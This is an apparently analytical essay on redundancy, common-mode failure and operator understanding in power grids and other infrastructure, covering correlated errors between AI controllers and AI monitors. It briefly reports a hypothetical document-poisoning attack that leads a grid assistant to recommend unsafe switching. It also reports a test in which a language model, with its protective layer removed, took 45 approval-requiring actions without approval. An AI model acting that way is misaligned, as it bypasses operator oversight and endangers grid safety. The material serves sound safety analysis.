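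Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

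Six of the versions never failed, and every other version was right more than 99 percent of the time. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would, and in some tests eight failed at once. If every version had failed independently in 1 test out of 100, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together even once in the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000. The likely reason is that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. When the researchers asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

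Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and its designers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The students were mostly inexperienced, so professional teams might do better. Downer reports that in experiments, different designs have proved safer than identical copies, though less safe than they would be if they failed independently. In practice, it is hard to know how much less safe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates such systems need.

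### Different AI models, the same mistakes

Writing separate versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI now writes code cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Companies also commonly use one AI model to check another. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random choice would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those weaker than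 itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Voting among models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

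Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, since they often include a tempting wrong answer. But forecasting has no such options, and there *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies. For human forecasters the usual figure is 0.1 to 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means that errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.)

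The study closest to an AI monitor is by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Two models judged the same statements, and the researchers counted how often both accepted a false one. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of false statements, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

share that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

In one set of tests, each model's judgement was read from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the models, the share rose slightly. These models made many errors, so they would often have been wrong together by chance alone.

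The correlation matters far more at the much lower error rates that infrastructure needs. The table applies the formula to a controller and a monitor that each accept 1 dangerous command in 100.

| Correlation between errors | Both accept a dangerous command |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 1 time in 374 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 1 time in 273 |

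Based on these figures, choosing a monitor from a different model family is worthwhile, but its errors would still be far from independent of the controller's. However, the correlations come from language models judging statements and may differ for controllers that make few errors. None of these studies tested software that runs physical equipment.

### One flight plan, two shutdowns

On August 28, 2023, a public holiday in England and Wales, the software that automatically processes flight plans for UK air traffic control failed after receiving a plan at 8:32 a.m. for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software picks out the part of each route that crosses UK airspace and passes it to the controllers. It had handled more than 15 million plans in five years.

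The plan was valid, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). A European system had added extra waypoints to it, as usual. The software then went wrong in four steps:

1. It found the point where the route entered UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point and rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
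3. It tried the next waypoint, Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The flight now seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it, so the software shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers.

The backup took over at once. It had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, but it applied the same logic to the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

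Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software processed about 800 at busy times. Another system held flight data for the next four hours, which gave engineers some time, though the data grew less accurate as flights changed. They spent those hours on checks and restarts. The log did not show which plan had caused the trouble, and NATS, the air traffic company, did not call the software's manufacturer until 12:39. The manufacturer's staff isolated the faulty message within 20 minutes, before anyone knew why it was a problem. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m. No flight was in danger, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

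NATS's own design guide contained a step that would have handled this case, but the manufacturer accidentally left it out of the code. That omission disabled both layers, so this was mainly a common-mode failure, although NATS correctly stresses that six unusual conditions had to coincide and that nobody can test every combination. The engineers' long search for the cause fits Perrow's account better than the failure itself does.

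The backup could protect against a broken computer or a power cut, but it shared the flaw that caused that morning's failure. A better backup would have set the one problem plan aside for staff to enter by hand and continued processing the rest. Similarly, a copy of a learned controller on a second server would have the same weakness as the original in conditions unlike its training.

### A race between redundant programs

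Redundancy didn't help in the British failure, but it helped cause the Amazon cloud failure of October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three redundant programs that updated the internet addresses of a widely used database. One was running unusually late and wrote an old address plan over a newer one. It had checked that its plan was current before it started, but didn't check again. Another program, which had just finished applying the newer plan, then deleted the old one as out of date. That left the database with no address, and people had to repair the record by hand.

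The database was unreachable for nearly three hours, and related problems lasted into the next afternoon. No hardware had broken, and the race could not have happened if only one program had been running. But relying on one program would have created a single point of failure, so the sensible repair is to keep more than one and check the plan's age again at the moment of writing.

In the same outage, automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment whose network settings had not yet arrived, so the system took working capacity out of service. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off the automatic response. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer (a device that spreads traffic among servers) can remove when health checks fail.

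### When a backup helps

High-reliability researchers would say that these cases show bad redundancy, not a fault in the principle. Rochlin and colleagues counted redundancy among the aircraft carriers' main strengths and, as Downer notes, criticized managers who would cut it for efficiency. The sailors who listen in on the arresting-engine settings do different jobs in different parts of the ship, so they are unlikely to all miss the same error. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn similarly replies that Sagan's arguments show the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards bring no benefit.

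Aviation gives this reply some support. On one Lockheed L-1011, the same staff had serviced all three engines and left the oil seals off each one. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. An organization can therefore make its backups more independent if it knows what they share, but Perrow's argument still applies to links that nobody has noticed.

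Four conditions make a backup for an AI controller more likely to help.

| Condition | What it guards against | Example on a grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different data | One bad reading misleads both layers | The monitor has its own voltage sensors |
| Different method | Both layers contain the same flaw | A physics formula checks a learned controller |
| Simple logic | The backup has hidden faults of its own | A few fixed limits that engineers can test thoroughly |
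| Authority only to move to a safe state | A false intervention does serious harm | The monitor can block a command but can't invent one |

Different data is often the hardest to arrange. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. These methods fail for different reasons, but Downer points out that violent shaking or moisture could still damage several of the instruments together. Simple logic also has a drawback, because a monitor with a few fixed limits will miss dangers that a more elaborate one might catch.

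The last condition depends on having a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red, so a false alarm only delayed some trains. A power grid can't just stop, so the nearest equivalent to a red light is to reject the latest command and return to a fixed rule with plenty of margin. That fallback must also be safe when many monitors trigger it at once. The operators of the data centers that switched to batteries together had not ensured this.

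A backup also has to work on the day someone needs it, and one that sits idle can fail without anyone noticing. If such failures happen at random, then roughly:

share of time the backup is dead = failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A backup that fails once in ten years is out of service about 5 percent of the time if staff test it yearly, and about 0.4 percent of the time if they test it monthly. But testing can also disable a backup, as it did the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island.

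## Whether operators can understand interactions, with or without AI tools

When the backups fail or make things worse, the remaining defense is a person who works out what is happening and responds sensibly. A system accident in Perrow's sense happens only if operators fail to do this in time, so software that helps them understand their system could prevent some of these accidents without changing the equipment.

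### State, reasons and interactions

Operators can lack three kinds of knowledge. Opacity of state means they don't know what condition the system is in, such as which lines are out of service. Opacity of reasons means they don't know why a controller acted as it did. Opacity of interaction means they don't know how the actions of several controllers combine.

The earlier example of two controllers shows why solving one kind of problem leaves the others unsolved. Each controller corrects 110 percent of the same error, so together they turn an error of 100 into −120.

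| Kind of opacity | What the operator needs to know | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The error is now −120 | A working sensor and display |
| Reasons | Controller A measured 100 and applied −110 | An explanation of A's rule |
| Interaction | A and B together applied −220 | A display that adds up both commands |

A complete and truthful explanation of controller A's action would be that it measured an error of 100 and corrected for 110 percent of it, and the explanation for B would be identical. Neither explanation would mention the other controller, because neither controller uses the other's command as an input. An operator who read the two explanations on separate screens could reasonably conclude that each controller had overcorrected slightly but harmlessly.

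An operator who saw the total could switch off one controller without knowing why either used 110 percent. Seeing the interaction may therefore be more useful for stopping an accident than understanding why the controllers acted as they did. But operators need to know the state of the system to do either, and in the largest blackout in North American history they didn't know it.

### Ohio, August 14, 2003

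The blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for spotting dangers on the grids of FirstEnergy and neighboring utilities. Both lost track of the grid's condition that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

MISO's main tool was a state estimator, which combines thousands of imperfect meter readings with a mathematical model of the grid. In simplified form, it looks for the voltages that solve:

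minimize Σ [(reading − value predicted by the model) ÷ usual error of that meter]²

A second program then uses the estimator's result to check the N-1 rule. If the model contains a line that is actually out of service, no set of voltages fits the readings, and the estimator can't give a usable answer.

The estimator failed at 12:15 p.m. because nobody had updated the model after a line in Indiana went out. An analyst turned off the automatic run, which normally started every five minutes, and fixed the model by about 1 p.m., but went to lunch without turning the automatic run back on. Staff noticed at about 2:40, but the estimator failed again because another line had gone out at 2:02. An engineer suspected that line, but a MISO operator insisted that it was in service. About 20 minutes later, a phone call to PJM confirmed that it was out. The tools were working automatically again by 4:04,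 two minutes before the collapse began to spread.

Johnson points out in *Establishing Public Policy as a Primary Cause of Engineering Failure* that the estimator was working as intended when it reported the first mismatch between the grid and the model. The staff needed hours to work out which lines had caused it.

FirstEnergy's trouble was harder to notice, because its alarm software stopped without any warning.

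| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:14 p.m. | The alarm software stalls | No alarms, so no serious trouble |
| 2:32 | The neighboring utility AEP calls about a line that briefly disconnected at 2:27 | Nothing on their screens supports this |
| 2:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one | Still unaware, although technicians know about the servers |
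| 3:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | Unaware |
| 3:32 | A second line does the same | Something is wrong, but probably on another system |
| 3:41 | A third line disconnects for good | At 3:42, one operator tells the technicians that nothing is updating |
| 3:45 | AEP calls about overloaded lines | The supervisor thinks they are losing the system |
| 4:06 | A fourth line disconnects and the cascade spreads | Too late to act |

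The backup server failed because the alarm program it took over was already stalled. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. Meanwhile, screens that normally refreshed every few seconds took up to 59 seconds. Some paper charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, which made the grid look steady.

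The operators got plenty of clues in calls from AEP, MISO, PJM and a nuclear plant. But they rarely shared these clues with each other, and they trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, over the callers. One operator said the trouble had to be in local distribution or "somebody else's problem". AEP made a similar mistake, dismissing evidence from its own equipment as a fluke.

Knowing part of the grid's state wasn't enough either. At 3:35 AEP saw that a line was overloaded and asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power transfers. Neither knew that another major line had already gone out of service. Investigators found that the cut would barely have helped, because most of the power on the overloaded line was serving local customers. By 3:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have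 been too late.

NERC's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), attributed the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organizations, and rejected explanations such as a failed alarm processor. Although NERC was right that better tree trimming would have prevented the blackout, the event still fits Perrow's definition of a normal accident because the operators couldn't piece the failures together in time.

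Overloads spread from line to line, a familiar physical interaction that MISO's software was designed to predict. The operators' main problem was that they couldn't see the state of the grid, so a reliable alarm and a working map might have been enough. With learned controllers on the same grid, they would also have had to work out why the equipment was changing its own settings.

### How explanation methods work

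Engineers have several ways to approximate a learned controller's reasons. Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose a controller cuts a wind farm's output by 40 megawatts when line A is overloaded and line B is out of service. A common method, the Shapley value, averages the effect of adding each condition in every possible order. With two conditions, the share for A is:

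½ × [cut with A alone − cut with neither] + ½ × [cut with both − cut with B alone]

Two quite different controllers can get the same result:

| | Cut with A alone | Cut with B alone | Cut with both | Credit to A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller 1 | 20 MW | 20 MW | 40 MW | 20 and 20 |
| Controller 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 MW | 20 and 20 |

An operator who sees equal credit may expect the cut to halve when line B returns to service. Controller 1 would do that, but Controller 2 would cancel the whole cut and put 40 megawatts back onto an overloaded line. The attribution is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show how the two conditions interact, which the operator needs to know.

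A surrogate model is a simple rule, such as a short decision tree, that engineers fit to the controller's inputs and outputs. People can read the rule, and engineers can measure how often it agrees with the controller. But most of the data come from ordinary days. If one record in a thousand is an emergency, a surrogate that is wrong in every emergency can still agree with the controller 99.9 percent of the time.

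Example-based explanation shows the operator past cases that resemble the current one, or the smallest change in conditions that would have led the AI to act differently. This suits experienced operators, who already reason from past events. When failures combine in a new way, however, even the closest past case may be a poor match, so the display should also show how much it differs from the current one.

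All three methods describe one controller at a time. They could reveal an interaction only if engineers applied them to a model of all the controllers and the equipment together, and the engineers would have to know beforehand what to include in that model.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), a review, suggests that whether to give up some accuracy for a model people can understand depends on the industry. Maintenance staff need the reasons behind a detected fault, while aerospace might put accuracy first so that people can act promptly. But an accurate label leads to prompt action only if everyone knows what to do about that fault. At Three Mile Island, the right response depended on details that a label such as "leak" would have left out.

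### Do explanations help people find faults?

The most encouraging result comes from a Siemens factory. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared workers who saw only an AI's prediction with workers who also saw a heatmap, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of an image behind the prediction. Average balanced accuracy, which weights each type of case equally, was 88.6 percent without the heatmap and 96.3 percent with it. Of the workers with the heatmap, 73.1 percent did better than the AI alone, so they evidently caught some of its mistakes.

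A heatmap works well when a person can look at the highlighted spot and check it. A grid operator usually can't check a suspicious voltage by looking at it, and by the time someone drives to the substation, the situation has changed.

In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), 45 people tried to diagnose why a robot had failed and propose a solution. Any explanation helped them identify the failed action, but their solutions improved significantly only when the explanation also described the robot's surroundings. On a power grid, a controller's surroundings include the actions of other controllers, so an explanation that covers only one controller may help people identify the fault without helping them fix it.

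### Tools for the control room

Situational-awareness tools for control rooms fall into three overlapping categories. One is alarm triage software, which groups alarms that probably share a cause and ranks them by urgency. EPRI's aLLarMa and the dashboard that Choi describes both use language models to do this.

A digital twin is a simulation that runs alongside the real system and updates itself from live measurements. Operators can try an action on the twin before using it on the power grid. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) monitors the grid, simulates the likely effects of several learned recommendations and leaves the choice to the operator. It takes less than three seconds.

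Language-model assistants accept questions in ordinary language and run the engineering software needed to answer them. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, then called NREL, proposed one for control rooms called eGridGPT. Newer designs restrict the language model much more. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant connected to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. Its language model can only choose approved tools and fill in their settings. Separate software performs the calculations, inserts every number the operator sees, and blocks any action with side effects until the operator approves it.

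A few tools are already in use. The Dutch-German grid operator TenneT uses GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions leaves full control with the human, and such tools still need better measures of uncertainty and robustness. Viebahn (2025) evaluated the user experience of GridOptions, which is a sensible step in design, but operators can like a tool that doesn't help them diagnose faults any better.

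### What the trials found

The most informative trial with people used a simulated formaldehyde plant instead of a grid. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had the basic alarm system, the second had a system that filtered out less critical alarms, and the third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI tool that detected faults early, described their consequences and gave recovery steps adapted to the situation.

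Each person handled three scenarios. The table compares the AI group with the group that had everything except the AI.

| What failed | Flood of alarms? | Difference with AI | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control in a tank | No | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | No significant difference |
| The main nitrogen supply | No | The same, plus more accurate settings | No significant difference |
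| Temperature control near the reactor | Yes | More alarms acknowledged, little else | No significant difference |

The AI made people faster at the simpler problems but helped them little in the alarm flood, the scenario most like a system accident. Simple filtering helped more in the flood, where the group with filtered alarms had a lower error rate than the group with the basic system (p = 0.034), although its settings were less accurate. That result is shaky because the study made 96 statistical comparisons, and about five would fall below 0.05 by chance. The evidence for the AI's gains in speed is much stronger, with p-values that round to zero.

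*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 47 people on the same simulator, probably including some of the same participants. The abstract reports that the AI increased situational awareness, but the detailed results show that people with the AI reported less awareness and performed worse overall. They reacted faster and had fewer alarms, but recovered the plant about as often as people without the AI. Eye tracking showed that they concentrated more on the AI's suggestion than on the procedure. This suggests that a tool can speed up an operator's response while weakening their own understanding of the plant.

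Other results are more favorable. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to choose the right procedure for a fault at a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25 percent. However, choosing a procedure requires that somebody has already written one for the fault.

Most newer evaluations test the software without operators. The Greek assistant succeeded in 93.7 percent of 590 runs covering 118 types of task. Its safety rules held in all 1,416 runs of a separate test with four language models. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the protective layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without waiting to get it. This is good evidence for putting limits outside the model, but it doesn't show whether operators understood the grid better. Argonne National Laboratory reports that its GridMind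 assistant gave consistently correct results on standard test grids with several language models. *Large Language Model Assisted Operational Monitoring for Battery Energy Storage System* (2026) leaves measurements of operators' time and success to future work.

Adding a language model to a diagnostic tool can lose information. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models data from a simulated chemical plant and a diagnosis from a conventional statistical program, which was sometimes wrong.

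| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the program's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| The program alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between the models' own answers and the program's | 92.8% |

The models usually erred by failing to correct their own wrong diagnoses. They did so in 140 of the 295 cases where only the program's diagnosis was right, but gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases. The prompt described the program's diagnosis as a prior rather than physical evidence, which may have encouraged this, but explicit instructions to weigh the two sources didn't close the gap. A control room that adds a language model should therefore keep the original tool's answer visible beside the model's.

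### Is an interaction still complex once people can see it?

The hopeful argument is that a tool makes a system less complex for its operators, in Perrow's sense, if it reveals a hidden interaction in time for them to act, even though the equipment is the same. Chemical plants and grids have become more manageable as instruments improved. A gauge showing the water level in the reactor would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island more than any explanation of the pressurizer.

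"In time" is a demanding condition:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until serious harm

In Ohio, 61 minutes passed between the loss of the first major FirstEnergy line and the start of the wider cascade. The operators took about 40 of those minutes to recognize that their own system was in trouble. A tool that reported the lost line within a minute would have given them most of an hour to respond, though FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and would have had to send people to disconnect the rest. In Spain in 2025, operators had 79 seconds. Even a correct recommendation after three seconds would have left them little time to read it, judge it and connect the equipment by hand. A tool that acted on its own recommendations could save that time, but it would be another closed-loop controller that could interact with the others.

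Digital twins are more useful when operators run them ahead of time. If a twin reveals a dangerous combination in the morning, operators may have hours to prevent it. But a twin can reveal only interactions between things it includes. For example, a twin without the data centers' dip counters would not have predicted the 2024 event, in which data centers switched to batteries together after a fault.

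The best argument against the view that tools can help operators understand interactions is that a tool is itself a component, and trouble on the grid can disable it. MISO's state estimator, in effect an early, limited digital twin, stopped working because lines went out, just when MISO most needed it. A modern twin has the same weakness if its map of the grid is wrong. An AI tool also learns mostly from past events, so it may misclassify a new combination of failures as a familiar, harmless one. If a tool correctly diagnoses 90 percent of faults in testing, but half of real emergencies also corrupt its data, it may correctly diagnose only 45 percent of emergencies.

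Bad advice can also spread. Thapa and colleagues imagine an attacker who corrupts the documents a grid assistant relies on, so that it recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator accepts the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure, and other software reuses the same false information. The scenario is hypothetical, but the initial corruption is the only unusual failure it requires.

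Engineers can reduce some of these risks cheaply. A tool can send a test alarm every minute, so that operators know it has failed if the alarms stop. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for its own failure. Operators could also check the tool against separate sensors or a wall map with its own data feed. Utilities also need better records. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without that record, they can't tell after a near miss whether the tool helped.

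On this evidence, a tool reduces complexity when its model includes the relevant equipment, its data survive the event and operators have minutes instead of seconds. If any of these conditions fails, the tool becomes another part that operators have to understand.

### What a convincing trial would measure

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), from the French grid operator RTE, proposes judging AI agents for grid studies by technical metrics and practitioner feedback. For control-room tools, researchers would also need to test operators' understanding directly. They could pause a simulator at unannounced moments and ask operators which equipment is out, why a controller just acted, and what would happen if they switched another controller off. The correct answers would be available from the simulator, so researchers could separately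 score how well operators understand the state of the grid, the reasons for a controller's actions, and the interactions between controllers.

The participants should be working operators in their usual teams, because in Ohio the clues were spread among several people. The comparison group should have good alarm filtering and on-screen procedures, as in Amazu and colleagues' trial, so that researchers don't credit the AI with the benefits of these ordinary improvements. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has a control center that would suit such work. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes plans to use the center for training and human-factors studies.

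The trial would also have to be larger than those so far. To have a good chance (about 80 percent) of detecting a difference d between two failure rates that average p, each group needs roughly:

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in errors with the AI, but their study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. They analyzed 21 people who used the AI. A trial with 21 people per group would reliably detect only a fall in failures as large as from 50 to about 10 percent. Detecting a fall from 50 to 25 percent takes about 60 people per group.

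A separate team should write the fault scenarios, including combinations the tool's developers have never seen. In some runs, the tool should receive stale data, stop responding or present wrong advice with confidence. Suppose operators fail in 20 percent of emergencies without the tool, 10 percent when its advice is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. The tool then reduces failures only if its advice is right in more than 80 percent of emergencies. Researchers can't estimate that share from the tool's record on routine alarms.

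## What supervising automation does to operators

Trials of control-room tools test today's operators, most of whom learned to run the system without AI. After ten years of supervising software that does the work, they may be less able to do it themselves, and their successors may never have learned how. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process industries, such as chemical plants, long before control systems used machine learning. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

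### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they now also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new setting with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Yet a takeover usually happens when something is wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

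Operators who only supervise a plant also lose their knowledge of how it behaves, because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing the results. The first supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

Automation can leave operators with very little practice. Suppose 40 operators handle 2,000 line problems a year, or 50 each. If an AI takes over 99 percent of the problems, 20 remain, so each operator handles an average of one every two years, and that one will probably be hard.

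Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail, which FirstEnergy's operators didn't do in 2003. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The job is also dull. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual.

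Her last objection is that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time when a company has installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person. A supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the company considered inadequate for the job.

### Does it apply to a controller that learns?

Operators lose practice whether the machine is a conventional program or a learned controller, but a learned controller's decisions are harder to check. An engineer can at least compare a conventional program's decisions with its written rules afterwards, while a learned controller has no readable rules to compare its decisions with.

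The tasks left to operators are also harder to identify when the controller is learned. Designers of a conventional program know which situations they left to people. With a learned controller, operators must handle the situations that differ too much from its training, and nobody has a complete list of those.

Bainbridge assumed that a person is the best available response to an unfamiliar fault. That may become less true as AI improves. If an AI handles most rare faults better than an out-of-practice operator, handing those faults to the operator makes things worse.

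The engineer Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, updated Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). Her five ironies include the difficulty of understanding an AI, the difficulty of adapting to it, and the obscurity of its limits. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, presents them to its industry in *Five AI paradoxes*. The difficulty of adapting adds most to Bainbridge's argument. Operators can learn to work around a machine's weaknesses if these stay the same, as California's operators did when they entered biased forecasts into their dispatch software. Each retraining of an AI can make such a workaround useless or harmful.

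Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, has already moved from advice to closed-loop control with its AI tool for control energy, the reserve that corrects mismatches between generation and consumption. According to Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, operators hardly used the first version, which only gave advice, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use, then between January and May 2025 turned the tool into an autopilot that decides how much control energy the grid needs and activates it.

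Operators still check the results regularly. But Steiner also writes that the complexity exceeds what people can analyze in real time, which is Bainbridge's objection. Operators can see whether the grid is in balance, but they probably can't tell whether the autopilot is using up reserves they will need an hour later. Steiner writes for the company and gives no figures on errors or operator takeovers.

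### Better until it fails

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. More automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. They had tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
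| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

These are rank correlations, which measure how consistent the effect was, not how large. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation improved the result, and −1 means that every increase made it worse.

The damage was most consistent when automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action. At that step, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure appears to come from only two experiments. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

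Professionals may behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness rose with automation, and they did not handle failures any worse. In a related paper, they cite Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to a power plant.

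Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this experiment, which guided crews through procedures, never failed. The failure was a plant valve that didn't close. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values, and only eight crews worked in each condition. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. The first point is decisive, because a tool that keeps working may well help people deal with a broken valve. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the effect holds for professional crews.

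One possible cause of the effect is over-reliance, which Abbas and colleagues saw signs of in their simulated formaldehyde plant. Studies of partly automated cars have had mixed results, with some finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*). People can also rely on a machine too little. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

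None of these experiments measures skill loss over years. That would require testing the same operators without the AI before they start using it and again years later.

### Grid, rail and air traffic operators

A European project called AI4REALNET is studying all three professions under full human control, full AI control, and an arrangement in which people and AI learn from each other. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, including measures of long-term effects on people, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. That progress report gives no results from operators.

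The project produced one study with operators. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested TenneT's GridOptions tool with all eight senior operators who used it. They scored 90 out of 100 for completing tasks and 69 for trust in AI. Three also rated their workload, at 0 out of 100, but the researchers had picked two of those three because they were especially good with the tool.

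The test included no case in which the AI gave poor advice, so it can't show whether operators would catch a mistake. The operators sometimes departed from the expected sequence by skipping the drawing that shows exactly which switches to move, because they already knew which ones. A successor who had learned the grid only through GridOptions might not know, and would have more reason to look at the drawing.

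Railways may offer a way to avoid some skill loss. Germany's rail network company, DB InfraGO, is piloting software that recommends how to resolve conflicts between trains. Zieger and Richta (2025) write that it should help dispatchers particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts. If dispatchers use it only then, they would do the routine work themselves and rely on the AI in hard situations, the reverse of what Bainbridge described. They would keep their everyday skills but get less practice at the decisions that matter most. Bainbridge's review gives some support for dividing the work this way. In one set of experiments it describes, people did better by hand when they had a single control task, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit.

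*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) finds that controllers continually judge how far they can trust colleagues, institutions and tools. It recommends protecting controllers' expertise and training them in what AI agents do well and badly.

### Two minutes to an overload

Suppose an AI has been running a grid in closed loop all afternoon. A line rated at 1,000 megawatts is carrying 940, and the flow is rising by 30 megawatts a minute as the wind picks up. The AI doesn't recognize the conditions and hands control to the operator, who has two minutes before the line reaches its limit.

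To act safely, the operator needs to know:

- which line is in trouble and how fast its load is rising;
- which substations the AI has moved out of their usual layout;
- whether any of its commands are still taking effect, and whether other controllers are still running;
- why it gave up, since a bad sensor calls for a different response from strong wind;
- which power plants or switches could relieve the line, and how quickly;
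- what the remedy would do to the other lines, including if one of them then failed.

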